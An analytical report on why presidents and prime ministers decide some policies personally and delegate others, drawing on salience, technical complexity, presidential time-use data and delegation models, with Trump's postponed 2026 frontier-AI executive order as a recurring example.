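# When heads of government decide policy themselves: issue salience, technical complexity and the case of frontier AI

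## What it means for a head of government to decide personally

Presidents and prime ministers are responsible for far more policy than one person has time to decide, so they leave most of it to staff, ministers and agencies. Political scientists, working mainly on the United States presidency, have tried to explain which matters reach the leader and which stay with specialists. In May 2026 Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order that officials in his administration had drafted on testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before their release. He did so hours before the ceremony because he did not like the text, as Binkley reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

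A head of government decides personally when he or she picks, changes or rejects an option, rather than signing what others have settled. Trump's choice to call off the ceremony was a personal decision in this sense. If it had gone ahead, an observer would have learned almost nothing about his part in the policy from his name on the order.

### Salience and complexity

Issue salience is how much attention an issue gets, and the term is unclear unless one says whose attention. Covid-19 became the top concern of voters worldwide once the virus spread, and economic worries rose again after 2021 as the crisis faded (Good Authority, 2024). Researchers often measure media attention by counting stories. In *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, Canes-Wrone and de Marchi (2002) searched 36 newspapers for coverage of bills that the House of Representatives voted on between 1989 and 2000.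 The median vote drew 24 stories, 27 votes drew none, and the North American Free Trade Agreement drew more than 1,000. An example of a leader's own attention is the long sessions John F. Kennedy spent with his advisers in the spring of 1963, working out a tougher civil rights bill than the one he had sent to Congress in February.

Attention is also different from importance. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that research on salience has long confused how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is, meaning how far people are from getting what they want. He traces the confusion to the usual measure of salience, a survey question that asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. He starts from the weight *b* that a person gives an issue, the position *S* that the person wants, and the position *Q* where policy actually stands.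 In the simplest version of his model, the issue is an important problem for that person to the degree

*b* × |*S* − *Q*|,

the weight times the gap between wish and policy. The survey answer is whichever issue scores highest.

Suppose someone gives defence a weight of 0.6 and the environment 0.3, and finds defence policy one unit away from what she wants and environmental policy four units away. Multiplying weight by distance gives defence 0.6 and the environment 1.2, so she names the environment as the most important problem although she cares twice as much about defence. Wlezien found a similar pattern in American polls from 1973 to 2000, where mentions of the economy rose as the leading economic indicators worsened. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found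 the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

A guarantee on bank deposits can matter a great deal to people and get no attention for years, as long as it works. Scholars sometimes use "salience" for both importance and attention. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes between the attention that important political actors give an issue and the importance it has for an individual. Attention is probably the better guide to what reaches a leader, since people have little reason to raise an issue that is in good order.

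The technical complexity of a policy choice is how much specialist knowledge it takes to predict its effects. When Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress in 1954 to expand Social Security, the federal pension scheme, his proposals included new formulae for computing benefits. Anyone could read the formulae, but forecasting their cost over thirty years requires actuaries.

Complexity is easily confused with secrecy because both reduce the number of people who can advise, but complexity limits who can judge a matter rather than who may know about it. The date of a planned military raid is secret but simple, and a briefing can tell a president all of it in ten minutes. A pension formula can be published in full, yet no briefing will give him the expertise to assess it. Some matters are both secret and complex. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the AI order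 Trump postponed would have had the National Security Agency lead classified benchmarking to determine which models the order covered.

Complexity is harder to measure than newspaper coverage. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi treat an issue as complex when citizens have little technical knowledge of it and no settled opinions. They therefore count business, financial, environmental, energy and trade policy as complex, and abortion, crime, drugs, guns, school prayer and civil rights as simple. This measures what the public knows, so it can be a poor guide to which questions need specialists. For example, most Americans have firm views on gun control, but predicting how many deaths a particular gun law would prevent is a hard statistical problem.

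Their data show that salience and complexity vary separately. They classify the 1993 trade agreement as complex, and it received enormous news coverage. The 1994 crime bill, which they classify as simple, received about as much. An act on environmental regulation on Indian land (complex) and one on drug treatment in federal prisons (simple) both drew no stories. A theory of which issues reach the leader has to cover all four cases.

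### Five steps of involvement

Delegation means leaving a choice to a minister, agency or official, whether by law, by order or by not attending to it. In 1995 Bill Clinton asked Congress for stricter auditing of workplace retirement accounts and backed the proposal in public, but the Labor Department's pension specialists had worked out its content.

Centralization is the movement of policy work from the departments to the leader's own office. In *Managing the President's Program*, Rudalevige (2002) contrasts Eisenhower's pension proposals, written by staff in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, with Clinton's 1993 health care plan. A White House task force under Hillary Clinton produced that plan with some five hundred people. Many were departmental employees, but they took part as individuals, and even the technical analysis stayed in the White House.

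Centralization describes where policy work is done, not whether the president makes the decision. A White House aide can settle a question without the president's knowledge, and a president can personally choose between options drafted by a distant agency. Rudalevige traced the origins of nearly four hundred presidential messages to Congress, sampled from the years 1949 to 1996, and found that more complex proposals were less centralized. This is good evidence that technical work tends to stay in the departments, but only indirect evidence about what presidents decide themselves. Technical work is also sometimes centralized. In the months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower had his science adviser's office, rather than the Defense Department, design the National Aeronautics and Space Administration.

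To keep the leader's own part separate from the staff's, it helps to place each choice on a scale.

0. **Unaware.** The leader does not know that anyone is making the choice.
1. **Informed.** The leader hears of it and leaves it alone.
2. **Signs.** The leader approves what others have settled. Eisenhower's pension proposals seem to belong here: the department prepared them, its secretary presented them to the Cabinet in November 1953, and he approved.
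3. **Chooses.** The leader picks among options that others have prepared. Notes by Kennedy's counsel Ted Sorensen from 1963 list such options, among them "One bill or several?"
4. **Starts, rewrites or reverses.** The leader sets a policy going, changes its substance or stops it. Kennedy's replacement of his weak February proposals with stronger ones fits, and so does Trump's refusal to sign.

Choices at steps 3 and 4 are personal decisions. Those at steps 0 to 2 are not, however large the policy.

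The hardest distinction to draw is between signing and choosing. If a memo offers a president three options and two are plainly absurd, the president who picks the third has chosen in form only. One policy can also involve choices at several steps, so it is usually safer to grade each choice than the policy as a whole. A leader who hands a matter to a minister has chosen who will decide, but the minister's policy still ranks low on the scale.

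The scale measures involvement, not influence. Officials who know a president's preferences will draft what he is likely to sign, so he can shape a text that he first sees on the day he signs it.

### Evidence for a place on the scale

A president's signature is poor evidence that he decided personally, because presidents sign so much that others have written. A later book by Rudalevige, summarized on the administrative law blog *Notice & Comment*, finds that departments and agencies do most of the drafting for about six in ten executive orders. Agencies outside the president's own executive office write 44 to 49 per cent of orders almost entirely. Some orders hardly involve policy. According to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*, until the 1970s the president had to issue one whenever a federal employee was to keep working past the mandatory retirement age.

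Speeches, too, can make a policy look like a president's personal decision when it wasn't. Clinton argued for the retirement-account bill in the first person plural, as presidents do, but the Labor Department had worked it out. Counting signatures can also miss personal decisions. When Trump stopped the AI order, he left no signed document, so a count would have omitted one of the clearer personal decisions of that spring.

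Internal records are better. Most presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have a daily diary, which Roll Call's *Presidential office hours FDR to Trump* (2018) says historians value because it logs what actually happened, while a public schedule shows what the White House planned and was willing to announce. But diaries usually stay closed for a couple of decades, if they are released at all. The National Archives' *Presidential Records* lists George W. Bush's as online, but not yet Barack Obama's. A diary also proves only that a meeting took place. To learn what the president did in it, one needs the options memo with his marks on it, or notes like Sorensen's.

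Memoirs can fill that gap, but memoirists tend to overstate how often they were present for decisions and how often the president agreed with them. A memoir is most useful where the writer admits to losing an argument or to deciding something the president never saw.

For recent decisions there is little evidence besides journalism, and its reliability depends on how many independent sources it draws on. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it", and cites unnamed people who knew of his conversations that week. Leaders claim credit for decisions, so Trump's statement alone does not prove that he made this one, but the other sources and the abrupt cancellation are consistent with it. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) relays Politico's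 report of an adviser's objections, so the two count as one report of those objections. Where only a single anonymous account places a leader at step 3 or 4, that placement should stay provisional until the government's records are opened.

### The central claim

This report tests the claim that a head of government's involvement in an issue rises with its salience and falls with its technical complexity. It also tests the claim that the leader's psychology, meaning their beliefs, temperament and habits of judgement, matters more when the leader is more involved.

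The sorting part makes two falsifiable predictions. If two matters are equally technical, the one with more public or media attention should stand higher on the scale, and if they get equal attention, the more technical one should stand lower. Salience here has to mean public or media attention. If it meant the leader's own attention, the first prediction would be close to a tautology, because a leader who is choosing among options is by definition attending to them.

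The timing of news coverage also matters. A president who takes up an issue makes news, so coverage after the decision may be an effect of it. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi count stories from both before and after each vote. That suits their question, since members of Congress who want re-election care about later publicity, but only stories from before the decision would be suitable evidence for the claim here.

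Relying on journalism can also bias the comparison between prominent and obscure issues. Reporters investigate who made a decision when the issue is already in the news, but almost nobody investigates whether the president knew about an obscure rule. Leaders' involvement in obscure issues will therefore look lower than it is, which could explain some of the apparent link between salience and personal involvement. This bias is smaller in archives, which is a reason to give older, well-documented cases extra weight.

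If the psychology part is right, replacing one leader with another who faced similar options would change policy more on matters at steps 3 and 4 than on those at steps 0 to 2. When a leader is unaware of a matter, the leader's temperament can affect it only indirectly, through appointments and officials' guesses about what would please the leader.

Either part of the claim could be false while the other is true. Salience and complexity might determine which matters leaders decide personally, as the claim says, while psychology makes little difference because any leader with the same advisers and voters would choose much the same thing. Rudalevige leans somewhat towards this view when he writes that "the office shapes the occupant as much as the reverse". Or psychology might matter a great deal while salience and complexity do not determine which matters those are, because leaders take up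 whatever interests them, technical or not, and leave prominent issues to others. Personality would then affect which matters they take up, before they choose among options.

The closest research tests related claims but does not cover presidents deciding policy personally. *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies* examines whether salience and complexity affected elected officials' willingness to direct four federal agencies through legislation from 1949 to 1996. *Salience, complexity and state resistance to federal mandates* (2015) applies the same two factors to American states that resisted four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act.

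*Speaking, Thinking, and Being President* (Beckmann and Kaminski 2023) coded archival records of Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's first term and found that how presidents use their scarce time depends on who holds the office. This gives psychological explanations some support, because it is some reason to expect the person to affect which matters get attention. It doesn't show whether Carter and Reagan, given the same options on the same day, would have chosen differently because of the kind of men they were.

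## How presidents divide their time and attention

Presidents delegate largely because they run out of time. Sullivan (2020), in *The President's Work in 100 Days*, used government logs to measure how ten presidents, from Eisenhower to George W. Bush, spent their first hundred days. The days of the last eight, from Lyndon Johnson onwards, averaged about fourteen and a half hours, seven days a week, including travel and time with family. The table shows how these eight divided an average day, with the minutes calculated from Sullivan's percentages.

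| Activity | Share of the day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and family time | 15.5% | 135 |
| Managing White House decision-making | 14.9% | 130 |
| Diplomacy | 13.6% | 118 |
| Managing the executive branch | 10.7% | 93 |
| Military command | 9.9% | 86 |
| Leading on legislation | 8.8% | 77 |
| Ceremonies | 8.8% | 77 |
| Public communication | 8.3% | 72 |
| Travel | 3.9% | 34 |
| Economy and budget | 2.8% | 24 |
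| Party leadership | 2.2% | 19 |
| Law enforcement | 0.5% | 4 |

Presidents spent about 24 minutes a day on the economy and the budget, which is enough time to choose between two finished tax plans but not to develop them. They spent the largest share of their working time managing the White House's own decision-making, which includes settling disputes between senior advisers. That share rose from 8.1 per cent under Eisenhower and Kennedy to 14.9 per cent under later presidents, so presidents seem to spend some of the time they save by delegating on managing the people they delegate to. According to Sullivan, a larger White House staff reduces this burden, while a staff with no clear hierarchy adds to it.

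### Speaking and thinking

Beckmann and Kaminski model the president as investing scarce time in two activities, "speaking" and "thinking", roughly the public performance of the office and the private work of deciding. Every president has the same twenty-four hours a day, but how much of that time he can use depends on his stamina (how long he can work), his priorities (which activity he puts first) and his efficiency (how much he gets done in an hour). The amount of usable time in turn affects how he divides it between the two activities.

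An invented example makes that last step clearer. Suppose one president can work fourteen hours a day and another ten, and each has five hours of unavoidable speeches and ceremonies. That leaves the first nine hours for thinking and the second five, so the second works 29 per cent less but has 44 per cent less time to think. He would have to leave more to others even if he wanted to decide just as much himself. If he got through his public duties in three hours instead of five, he would close half the gap in thinking time without working longer.

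The Conversation's *A brief history of presidential lethargy* reports that Bill Clinton was frustrated at having no time to think and ordered a formal study of his days. He wanted four free hours each afternoon and sometimes got half that. A second study, two years later, put his working week at 50 hours, with 36 per cent spent on public events, 29 per cent on regular meetings and 35 per cent on telephone and office work, which the study labelled "thinking time". That share rises to 64 per cent if meetings are also counted as thinking. Estimates of his working hours also vary. Sullivan's figures give Clinton more than seventeen hours a day in his first hundred days, or about 121 hours a week, probably because they cover nearly everything he did between getting up and going to bed.

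Beckmann and Kaminski tested the model on the same Carter and Reagan records they had used to find that the individual president matters. They looked first for differences in stamina, then for differences in priorities and efficiency, analyzing thinking and speaking separately.

According to Sullivan's figures, Carter's average day in his first hundred days ran from 6.37 in the morning to 11.37 at night, about seventeen hours. Reagan's began at 8.43 and lasted just under thirteen and a half hours. Part of the difference may come from the assassination attempt of 30 March 1981, which put Reagan in hospital for nearly two weeks of his first hundred days.

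Two presidents are a small sample, and Carter and Reagan also had different staffs, Congresses and crises, any of which could have affected their days. The Bedrosian Center's *Inside the Oval Office* summarizes a later talk in which Beckmann compared a representative sample of days under nine presidents from 1961 to 2008. He again found that the length of the day and the mix of activities depended greatly on the individual.

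Sullivan partly disagrees. He finds too little variation in how presidents divide their time among their duties to tell one president from another, and he finds that how long they work depends more on scheduling than on stamina. Carter spent an unusually large amount of time on Congress, but Sullivan attributes this to the new leaders in both houses.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Even among the presidents from Johnson onwards, Sullivan's own averages range from twelve hours a day for George W. Bush to more than seventeen for Clinton. If presidents shape their own schedules, as Beckmann argues in *The President's Day*, then "scheduling" partly reflects their priorities. The period also matters, because personal differences are probably smallest in the first hundred days, when every new president has to fill posts and meet allies. With only ten presidents, a failure to find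 differences is weak evidence that there are none. Broad categories may also hide differences, because two presidents can each spend two hours a day on diplomacy but focus on different countries.

### What a diary leaves out

The daily diaries behind these studies give little detail. According to the Reagan Library's *Daily Diary*, the logs of Reagan's days list start and end times, the people involved, and a brief description where an activity needs explaining. Such entries therefore often omit the subject of a meeting, and they have no place to record who made the decision.

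Donald Regan, Reagan's first Treasury secretary, claimed that he and the president never discussed economic policy one-to-one and that he learned Reagan's economic views from the newspapers. Sullivan checked the diary and found 58 encounters between them in the first hundred days, many with fewer than five people in the room, though none with the two men alone. He thinks it highly unlikely that Reagan's tax and budget plans never came up. That is a fair inference, but a list of meetings can't confirm it or show whether Reagan chose the tax cut from several options, approved a version that others had settled, or talked about something else.

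Decisions made on paper are even harder to trace. Sullivan finds that presidents increasingly take advice in written memoranda, which they consider alone. In a log, forty minutes of marking up an options memo can look the same as forty minutes of reading a newspaper. A meeting in the diary usually shows only that the president had a chance to hear of a matter, which is step 1 on the five-step scale of involvement, while time the president spends alone isn't evidence of involvement in any particular matter.

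Comparisons between presidents also depend on who kept the record. Roll Call notes that Truman's diary has few entries for the hours after he left the office, while Roosevelt's includes the people he drank and smoked with at midnight. Reagan's diary originally had gaps of up to three weeks, mostly when he was away from Washington, and is still thin for his days at Camp David and his ranch.

Sullivan finds that the president's day grew from about ten hours under Eisenhower and Kennedy to fourteen and a half from Johnson onwards, an increase of 45 per cent. (He gives 32 per cent because he measures the increase against the hours left in the day.) Some of this growth may be an effect of better record-keeping. The National Archives' *Presidential Daily Diaries* lists the records of Eisenhower and Kennedy as "appointments" and those of Johnson and his successors as daily diaries, and a list of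 appointments leaves out an evening of reading or telephone calls. Sullivan combines several kinds of log, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

Paste's *Donald Trump Whiles Away Nearly Two-Thirds of His Schedule* reports that leaked schedules from Trump's first term set aside about 297 of 503 hours for unstructured "Executive Time", which he mostly spent watching television, reading newspapers and telephoning aides, members of Congress and associates. Meetings on subjects such as policy and legislation accounted for 77 hours. George W. Bush, by contrast, had a tight calendar that was full months ahead, according to Axios' *How Trump's schedule compares to past presidents* (2019). UC Irvine's *Leaked calendars show how much Trump's ad hoc approach differs* (2019) quotes Beckmann calling Trump's case "highly unusual". The schedules show planned hours, so they are weaker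 evidence than a diary. Still, a president with this much open time is probably easier to reach by telephone, or through the news, than one whose staff has filled his day.

All these records are American. They are a poor guide to how prime ministers divide their time, because a prime minister also has to answer questions in parliament and keep the support of a cabinet.

### Speeches, trips and directives

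Researchers also infer a president's attention from what he does in public, which is easier to observe and covers a longer period. *Modeling the President's Security Agenda* (1999) uses public speeches to measure presidents' attention to foreign conflicts from October 1986 to November 1996. It finds that this attention is limited, and that a president who has been speaking about one conflict is less likely to take up another. Major events abroad and heavy news coverage did the most to draw presidents' attention to new conflicts. Trade with the countries involved mattered less, and the state of the American economy had no detectable effect.

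A speech on a subject shows that the president has reached step 1, since he has at least come across the subject in the text he read out. It is weak evidence of steps 2 to 4, because speechwriters may have chosen the topic, and a president can talk about a war for months while leaving the policy to his secretary of state.

Foreign trips are better evidence of effort, because a president has to make them in person. *Presidents Abroad* (Rider and Ostrander, 2019) compiles more than 750 trips to over a hundred countries across a century. It treats time and attention as limited resources and finds, consistent with this, that domestic politics affects when presidents travel. A trip shows that the president spent some of his own time on a country, but not what part he played in any agreement. He may have negotiated the terms himself (step 4) or signed what diplomats had already settled (step 2).

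*Prioritizer-in-chief*, a dissertation on the presidents from Reagan to Obama, combines ten kinds of presidential action between 1981 and 2014, including press conferences, budget messages, veto threats and executive orders. It treats involvement as a sequence in which a president first decides to get involved in policy at all, then weighs his responsibilities, the political situation and his own strength, and uses that assessment to pick policy areas and strategies. It argues that the structure of the office makes these choices depend on the president's mental and emotional capacities.

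The ten kinds of action belong at different places on the scale. An unscripted answer at a press conference suggests that the president knows about a matter, while an executive order shows only that he signed the order. A veto threat could be his own attempt to stop a bill or a routine statement by staff. The combined count is therefore a good measure of what an administration put forward in the president's name, but an imprecise measure of what he attended to himself.

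The longest data series, which covers presidential directives, is also the least direct measure of the president's own attention. Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Presidential policymaking, 1877–2020*, studied 59,048 documents, which they grouped into executive orders, proclamations and memoranda. Because many directives are ceremonial or routine, they rated each document's importance. They trained a statistical model on the words and word pairs in 11,033 documents with known or hand-assigned ratings, then used it to rate the other 48,015. They found large increases in directives over time. Foreign affairs accounted for much of the growth, and so did a shift from executive orders to memoranda, which a count of executive orders alone would miss.

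A directive normally counts only as step 2, and Kaufman and Rogowski do not claim that presidents devised the directives they signed. Their importance ratings also have a drawback for studying salience, because many come from an earlier study whose nineteen sources included media outlets. A directive can therefore rate as important partly because it was in the news. If presidents were found to be more involved in important directives, that result would already partly reflect media attention.

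### Displacement and inertia

Attention to one matter takes time from another, and the effect is strongest where the president has to act in person. Sullivan finds that extra time on diplomacy or military command comes out of personal time and out of managing decisions inside the White House. Advisers then presumably settle more of their disputes without him, which moves those matters down the scale without anyone deciding to delegate them. Extra time on Congress, the party or ceremonies takes a little time from each of several duties. A president can also postpone the choice by working longer, but in Sullivan's data a longer day leads to twice as much time off over the next three days.

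Those figures cover broad duties. Evidence on particular subjects comes from the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy. Snyder (2025) collected every issue raised at its meetings from 1947 to 1993 and found that the council was very likely to discuss a current crisis, but that managing crises reduced its attention to everything else. The choice of crises is partly political. *Presidential attentiveness to international crises* (Snyder, 2024) found that crises were less likely to get onto the agenda because of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress's attempt to limit the president's use of force. A president who attended a meeting was at step 1 or above on each item on its agenda.

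Displacement is much weaker for work that staff can produce. Cohen (2012), in *The Substantive Content of Presidential Agendas*, reports that presidents facing a hostile Congress send it more proposals in re-election years, expecting Congress to defeat the proposals and give them a campaign theme. Re-election years are among a president's busiest, so the number of proposals doesn't depend on how much free time the president has. Directives could also multiply over 140 years because signing one takes a minute.

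Work that only the leader can do suffers when he is busy. *Presidential Effort And International Outcomes* (2015) describes an "executive bottleneck" in which more diplomatic problems would always benefit from a president's time than he can address. When other demands on him grow, he spends less time on diplomacy and gets worse results. Malis and Thrall (2025) argue that because supervising an agency takes a leader's time, the agency's own preferences and abilities should matter most when that time is scarcest. They test this on American embassies, using staffing data from more than 150 State Department directories and the international agreements signed between 1989 and 2016, and treat re-election campaigns as the periods when presidents have the least time to supervise. If they are right, a re-election campaign can give an agency more freedom over a policy unrelated to the campaign.

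Attention also tends to persist. In the speeches on foreign conflicts, presidents kept returning to conflicts they had already discussed, and new ones were even less likely to get attention when the president was running for re-election. This may be partly because the conflicts themselves last, since almost any president would keep speaking about a war that went on for two years. But habit and organization probably contribute too. Once a president has taken up an issue, he has advisers assigned to it, meetings scheduled and public promises to keep.

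Sullivan finds in the diaries that a president's routine also persists. A crisis increases the time he gives to his constitutional duties, but he returns to normal almost at once. Kennedy insisted on keeping his usual schedule even during the Cuban missile crisis. The two findings are compatible because a president can return to his usual two hours of diplomacy and still spend them on the country that had the crisis.

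Both effects complicate the claim that salience brings matters to the leader. A matter can get heavy media attention and still stay with an agency because a war is taking up the president's time, or the president can keep handling it long after reporters have lost interest. The date a matter first reached the president is therefore better evidence for the claim than how long it stayed there.

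## Why salience draws decisions upward and complexity leaves them with agencies

Leaders delegate most matters because they have little time. The usual explanation of which matters they keep comes from research on regulation. In a 1986 article, the political scientist William Gormley argued that regulatory politics vary systematically with an issue's salience and complexity, and he identified four common patterns. The table gives an example of each.

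| | Simple issue | Complex issue |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Hearing room politics: banning smoking in restaurants | Operating room politics: nuclear safety after a reactor accident |
| Low salience | Street-level politics: inspecting restaurant kitchens | Board room politics: how much capital banks must hold |

Public attention gives politicians a reason to get involved in a decision, since voters may reward or punish them for the result. Complexity limits who can contribute usefully. Anyone can argue about a smoking ban, so elected officials fight over it in public. Bank capital rules set how much of its owners' money a bank must keep to absorb losses. Few people outside banks and their regulators pay attention to these rules, and fewer could check the calculations, so banks and regulators largely settle them between themselves. Kitchen inspections are routine enough for inspectors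 to rely on their own judgement. After a reactor accident, politicians have to respond, but they depend on engineers to tell them what would prevent another.

Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, had earlier sorted utility disputes in a similar way, by technical complexity and conflict among consumers. He expected citizens' groups to be effective on issues with low technical complexity. He also discussed "proxy" advocates, state officials such as attorneys general who argue on consumers' behalf. Proxies matter for leaders too, because a politician who lacks expertise can sometimes rely on an ally who has it.

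The grid shows who takes part in each kind of politics, but not whether a leader will decide an issue that is both salient and complex. Salience makes the leader more likely to decide, while complexity favours leaving the decision to the agency. Predicting which will happen requires a theory of what the leader gains and loses by delegating.

### A simplified model of delegation

Most theories of delegation start from a trade-off in which an agency knows more than the politician but may want something different. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares the choice Congress faces to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) examines which assumptions such theories depend on. The simplified version below replaces Congress with a single leader.

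Suppose a policy *p* produces the result *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *ω* is an effect that only an expert can foresee. *ω* has mean zero and variance σ². The leader wants *x* to be zero and loses *s*·*x*² when it isn't, where *s* is salience, meaning public or media attention. The leader has three options.

- He can delegate. The agency knows *ω* and sets *p* so that *x* equals *b*, the result it prefers. The leader loses *s*·*b*².
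- He can decide without expertise. His best guess is to set *p* at zero, which leaves *x* equal to *ω*. On average he loses *s*·σ².
- He can pay a cost *c*, mostly in time, to learn *ω* and then decide. He sets *p* to cancel *ω*, gets exactly what he wants and loses only *c*.

Greater complexity raises σ², because a guess is more likely to go badly wrong, and *c*, because learning takes longer. The table shows the losses for four matters, with *b* = 1 throughout.

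| Matter | *s* | σ² | *c* | Delegate | Decide without expertise | Learn and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, little attention | 2 | 4 | 10 | **2** | 8 | 10 |
| Complex, much attention | 20 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 | **10** |
| Very complex, much attention | 20 | 12 | 30 | **20** | 240 | 30 |
| Simple, little attention | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | **0.5** | 1 |

On the complex matter, the leader delegates when *s* is 2, because he loses only 2 by leaving it to the agency and would lose 10 by learning. When *s* is 20, he would lose 20 by delegating, so he learns and decides himself. If the matter becomes three times as hard, so that σ² is 12 and *c* is 30, he delegates again even though *s* is still 20.

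Salience multiplies the losses from delegating and guessing by the same factor, so it never makes guessing better than delegating. It only changes whether learning is worthwhile. As long as the agency's bias does less harm than a guess, the leader takes the matter over when *s* rises above *c*/*b*², which is 10 for the complex matter and 30 for the very complex one. Complexity therefore determines how salient a matter must be before the leader takes it over, which is how issues in Gormley's operating room work in the model.

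The bottom row of the table looks wrong because it has the leader deciding a simple matter that nobody is watching, when in practice he leaves kitchen inspections to inspectors. The model makes this error because it ignores the time a decision takes once the leader knows enough to make it. If every decision also takes up time worth 2 to him, then on the simple matter he loses 2.5 by deciding without expertise, 3 by learning first and 2 by delegating, so he delegates. His choices in the other three rows stay the same. His time is worth more during a war or a re-election campaign, so a matter must attract more attention before he decides it himself.

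The agency's bias matters as much as anything about the issue. If the agency wants what the leader wants, *b* is zero and he delegates however salient the matter becomes. He can also change *b*. Suppose that, for the complex matter that gets much attention, he appoints an agency head who halves *b*. His loss from delegating is then 20 × 0.25 = 5, which is less than the 10 he would lose by learning the matter. Heavy attention can therefore lead him to appoint a new agency head instead of deciding himself.

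Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. Squaring the losses makes the leader averse to risk, but Bendor and Meirowitz show that surprisingly few results in the literature need risk aversion. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the leader picks, which is often unrealistic because people usually know more about how existing policy works than about how a new one would. A leader without expertise can therefore take less risk by rejecting a proposal than by designing one. This may be why a president sometimes stops a technical policy that he could not have written. If the world is changing quickly, though, doing nothing can be as risky as acting.

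Delegation is also rarely all or nothing. Congress can let an agency set farm price supports, for example, but only between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark. Laussel and Long (2019) study limits of this kind on a politician whose preferences voters cannot fully observe. In their model, the best rule sets a floor and a cap and lets him choose between them, and the range widens as uncertainty about the state of the world grows. Complexity has the same effect in the simplified model. But *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the range need not widen with uncertainty when the world has only a limited number of possible states.

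The model also assumes that the leader knows *b*, σ² and *c*. A leader who underestimates how much he has to learn will take on matters he would do better to delegate.

### Complexity and delegation by Congress

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. Using published summaries, they counted the share of each law's major provisions that gave the executive branch authority to make policy. They then calculated a discretion score by reducing this share according to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, public hearings or a right of appeal. If 10 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, the share is 0.25. If the law also contains seven of the fourteen constraints, its score is half of that, or 0.125. The average score was 0.18 on a scale from zero to one.

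As predicted, Congress gave the executive more discretion on complex issues. The discretion score was about 0.04 lower, more than a fifth of the average, when the president's party did not control both chambers. Partisan conflict works like *b* in the model, since legislators lose more by delegating to an executive with different aims.

Epstein and O'Halloran's measure of complexity is a weak point. They assumed that committees handling complex issues hold more hearings, and they found that fifty more hearings per two-year Congress were associated with about 0.05 more discretion. But committees also hold hearings because an issue is in the news, or to find out which interest groups support a bill, so the count probably mixes complexity with salience. As a check, they used the number of agencies and subjects that each committee covered, and got similar results. However, a committee can cover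 many subjects without any of them being especially technical.

Taxation is the clearest exception to the tendency to leave technical policy to agencies. Few areas of policy are more technical, yet the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 major provisions and delegated nothing. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators can use narrow tax breaks to reward particular industries, and would lose that power if an agency wrote the rules. Airline safety also requires expertise, but Congress and the executive both want fewer accidents, and politicians get little credit for flights that land safely. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress would want to delegate airline safety even if it had unlimited time.

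Politicians tend to delegate technically complex subjects, but they will spend a lot of time keeping control of one when the details are worth enough to them. The same should apply to a president who thinks a technical choice is valuable to his supporters.

### Public attention and the detail of laws

Until the early 2000s, nearly all empirical research on political control of agencies examined whether attempts at control worked. In *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies*, Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003) asked instead when elected officials try to control agencies. They found that both salience and complexity helped predict when officials would use legislation to direct the four federal agencies in the study.

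This is the closest test of the sorting claim among the studies of Congress, because it includes both factors in the same analysis and covers nearly half a century. Its main limitation is that it covers only four regulatory agencies, which cannot represent the whole government, and counts only laws, which are a slow and public way to direct an agency. It would miss, for example, a president's phone call to an agency head.

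Lavertu (2015), in *For fear of popular politics?*, supports the link between attention and control but interprets it differently. He reused Epstein and O'Halloran's coding for 247 laws on 19 issues, passed between 1947 and 1992. He measured public attention by the share of Gallup poll respondents who named each issue as the country's most important problem. Earlier researchers, including Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner, had often counted newspaper stories instead (Lavertu 2013, *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, a draft of the same study). The Gallup question is closer to the public's own attention, but it has the flaw Wlezien identified, that people name an issue partly because things are going badly.

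In the draft, laws on low-attention issues delegated authority in an average of 36 per cent of their provisions, against 25 per cent for laws on high-attention issues. With controls for partisan conflict, the gap was just over 12 percentage points, so low-attention laws had 48 per cent more delegating provisions. In the published abstract, high-attention laws have 48 per cent fewer, which would be a larger difference. On the draft's raw averages, the reduction is about 31 per cent. The table shows eight of the 19 issues, and its third column gives the median share of respondents who named each issue between 1947 and 2004.

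| Issue | Laws | Typical share naming it | Provisions that delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 27 | 26.5% | 7% |
| Defence | 8 | 12.2% | 38% |
| Civil rights | 17 | 5.5% | 19% |
| Social welfare | 15 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Environment | 20 | 0.2% | 47% |
| Agriculture | 18 | 0% | 36% |
| Transportation | 18 | 0% | 33% |
| Foreign trade | 8 | 0% | 54% |

Complexity may explain some of this pattern. Congress delegated a lot in environmental and trade policy, which are technical, and little in civil rights, where the laws are simpler. Lavertu acknowledges that his main comparisons do not account for how much expertise each issue needs. But macroeconomics is also technical, and Congress hardly delegated at all there. Defence fits the salience explanation poorly because it had heavy public attention and above-average delegation, though the evidence comes from only eight laws.

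Lavertu also found that the attention an issue usually gets predicts delegation much better than the attention it was getting when Congress passed the law. Once he accounted for the usual level, attention at the time of passage barely improved the prediction. So a sudden burst of public interest does not seem to make Congress write more detailed laws.

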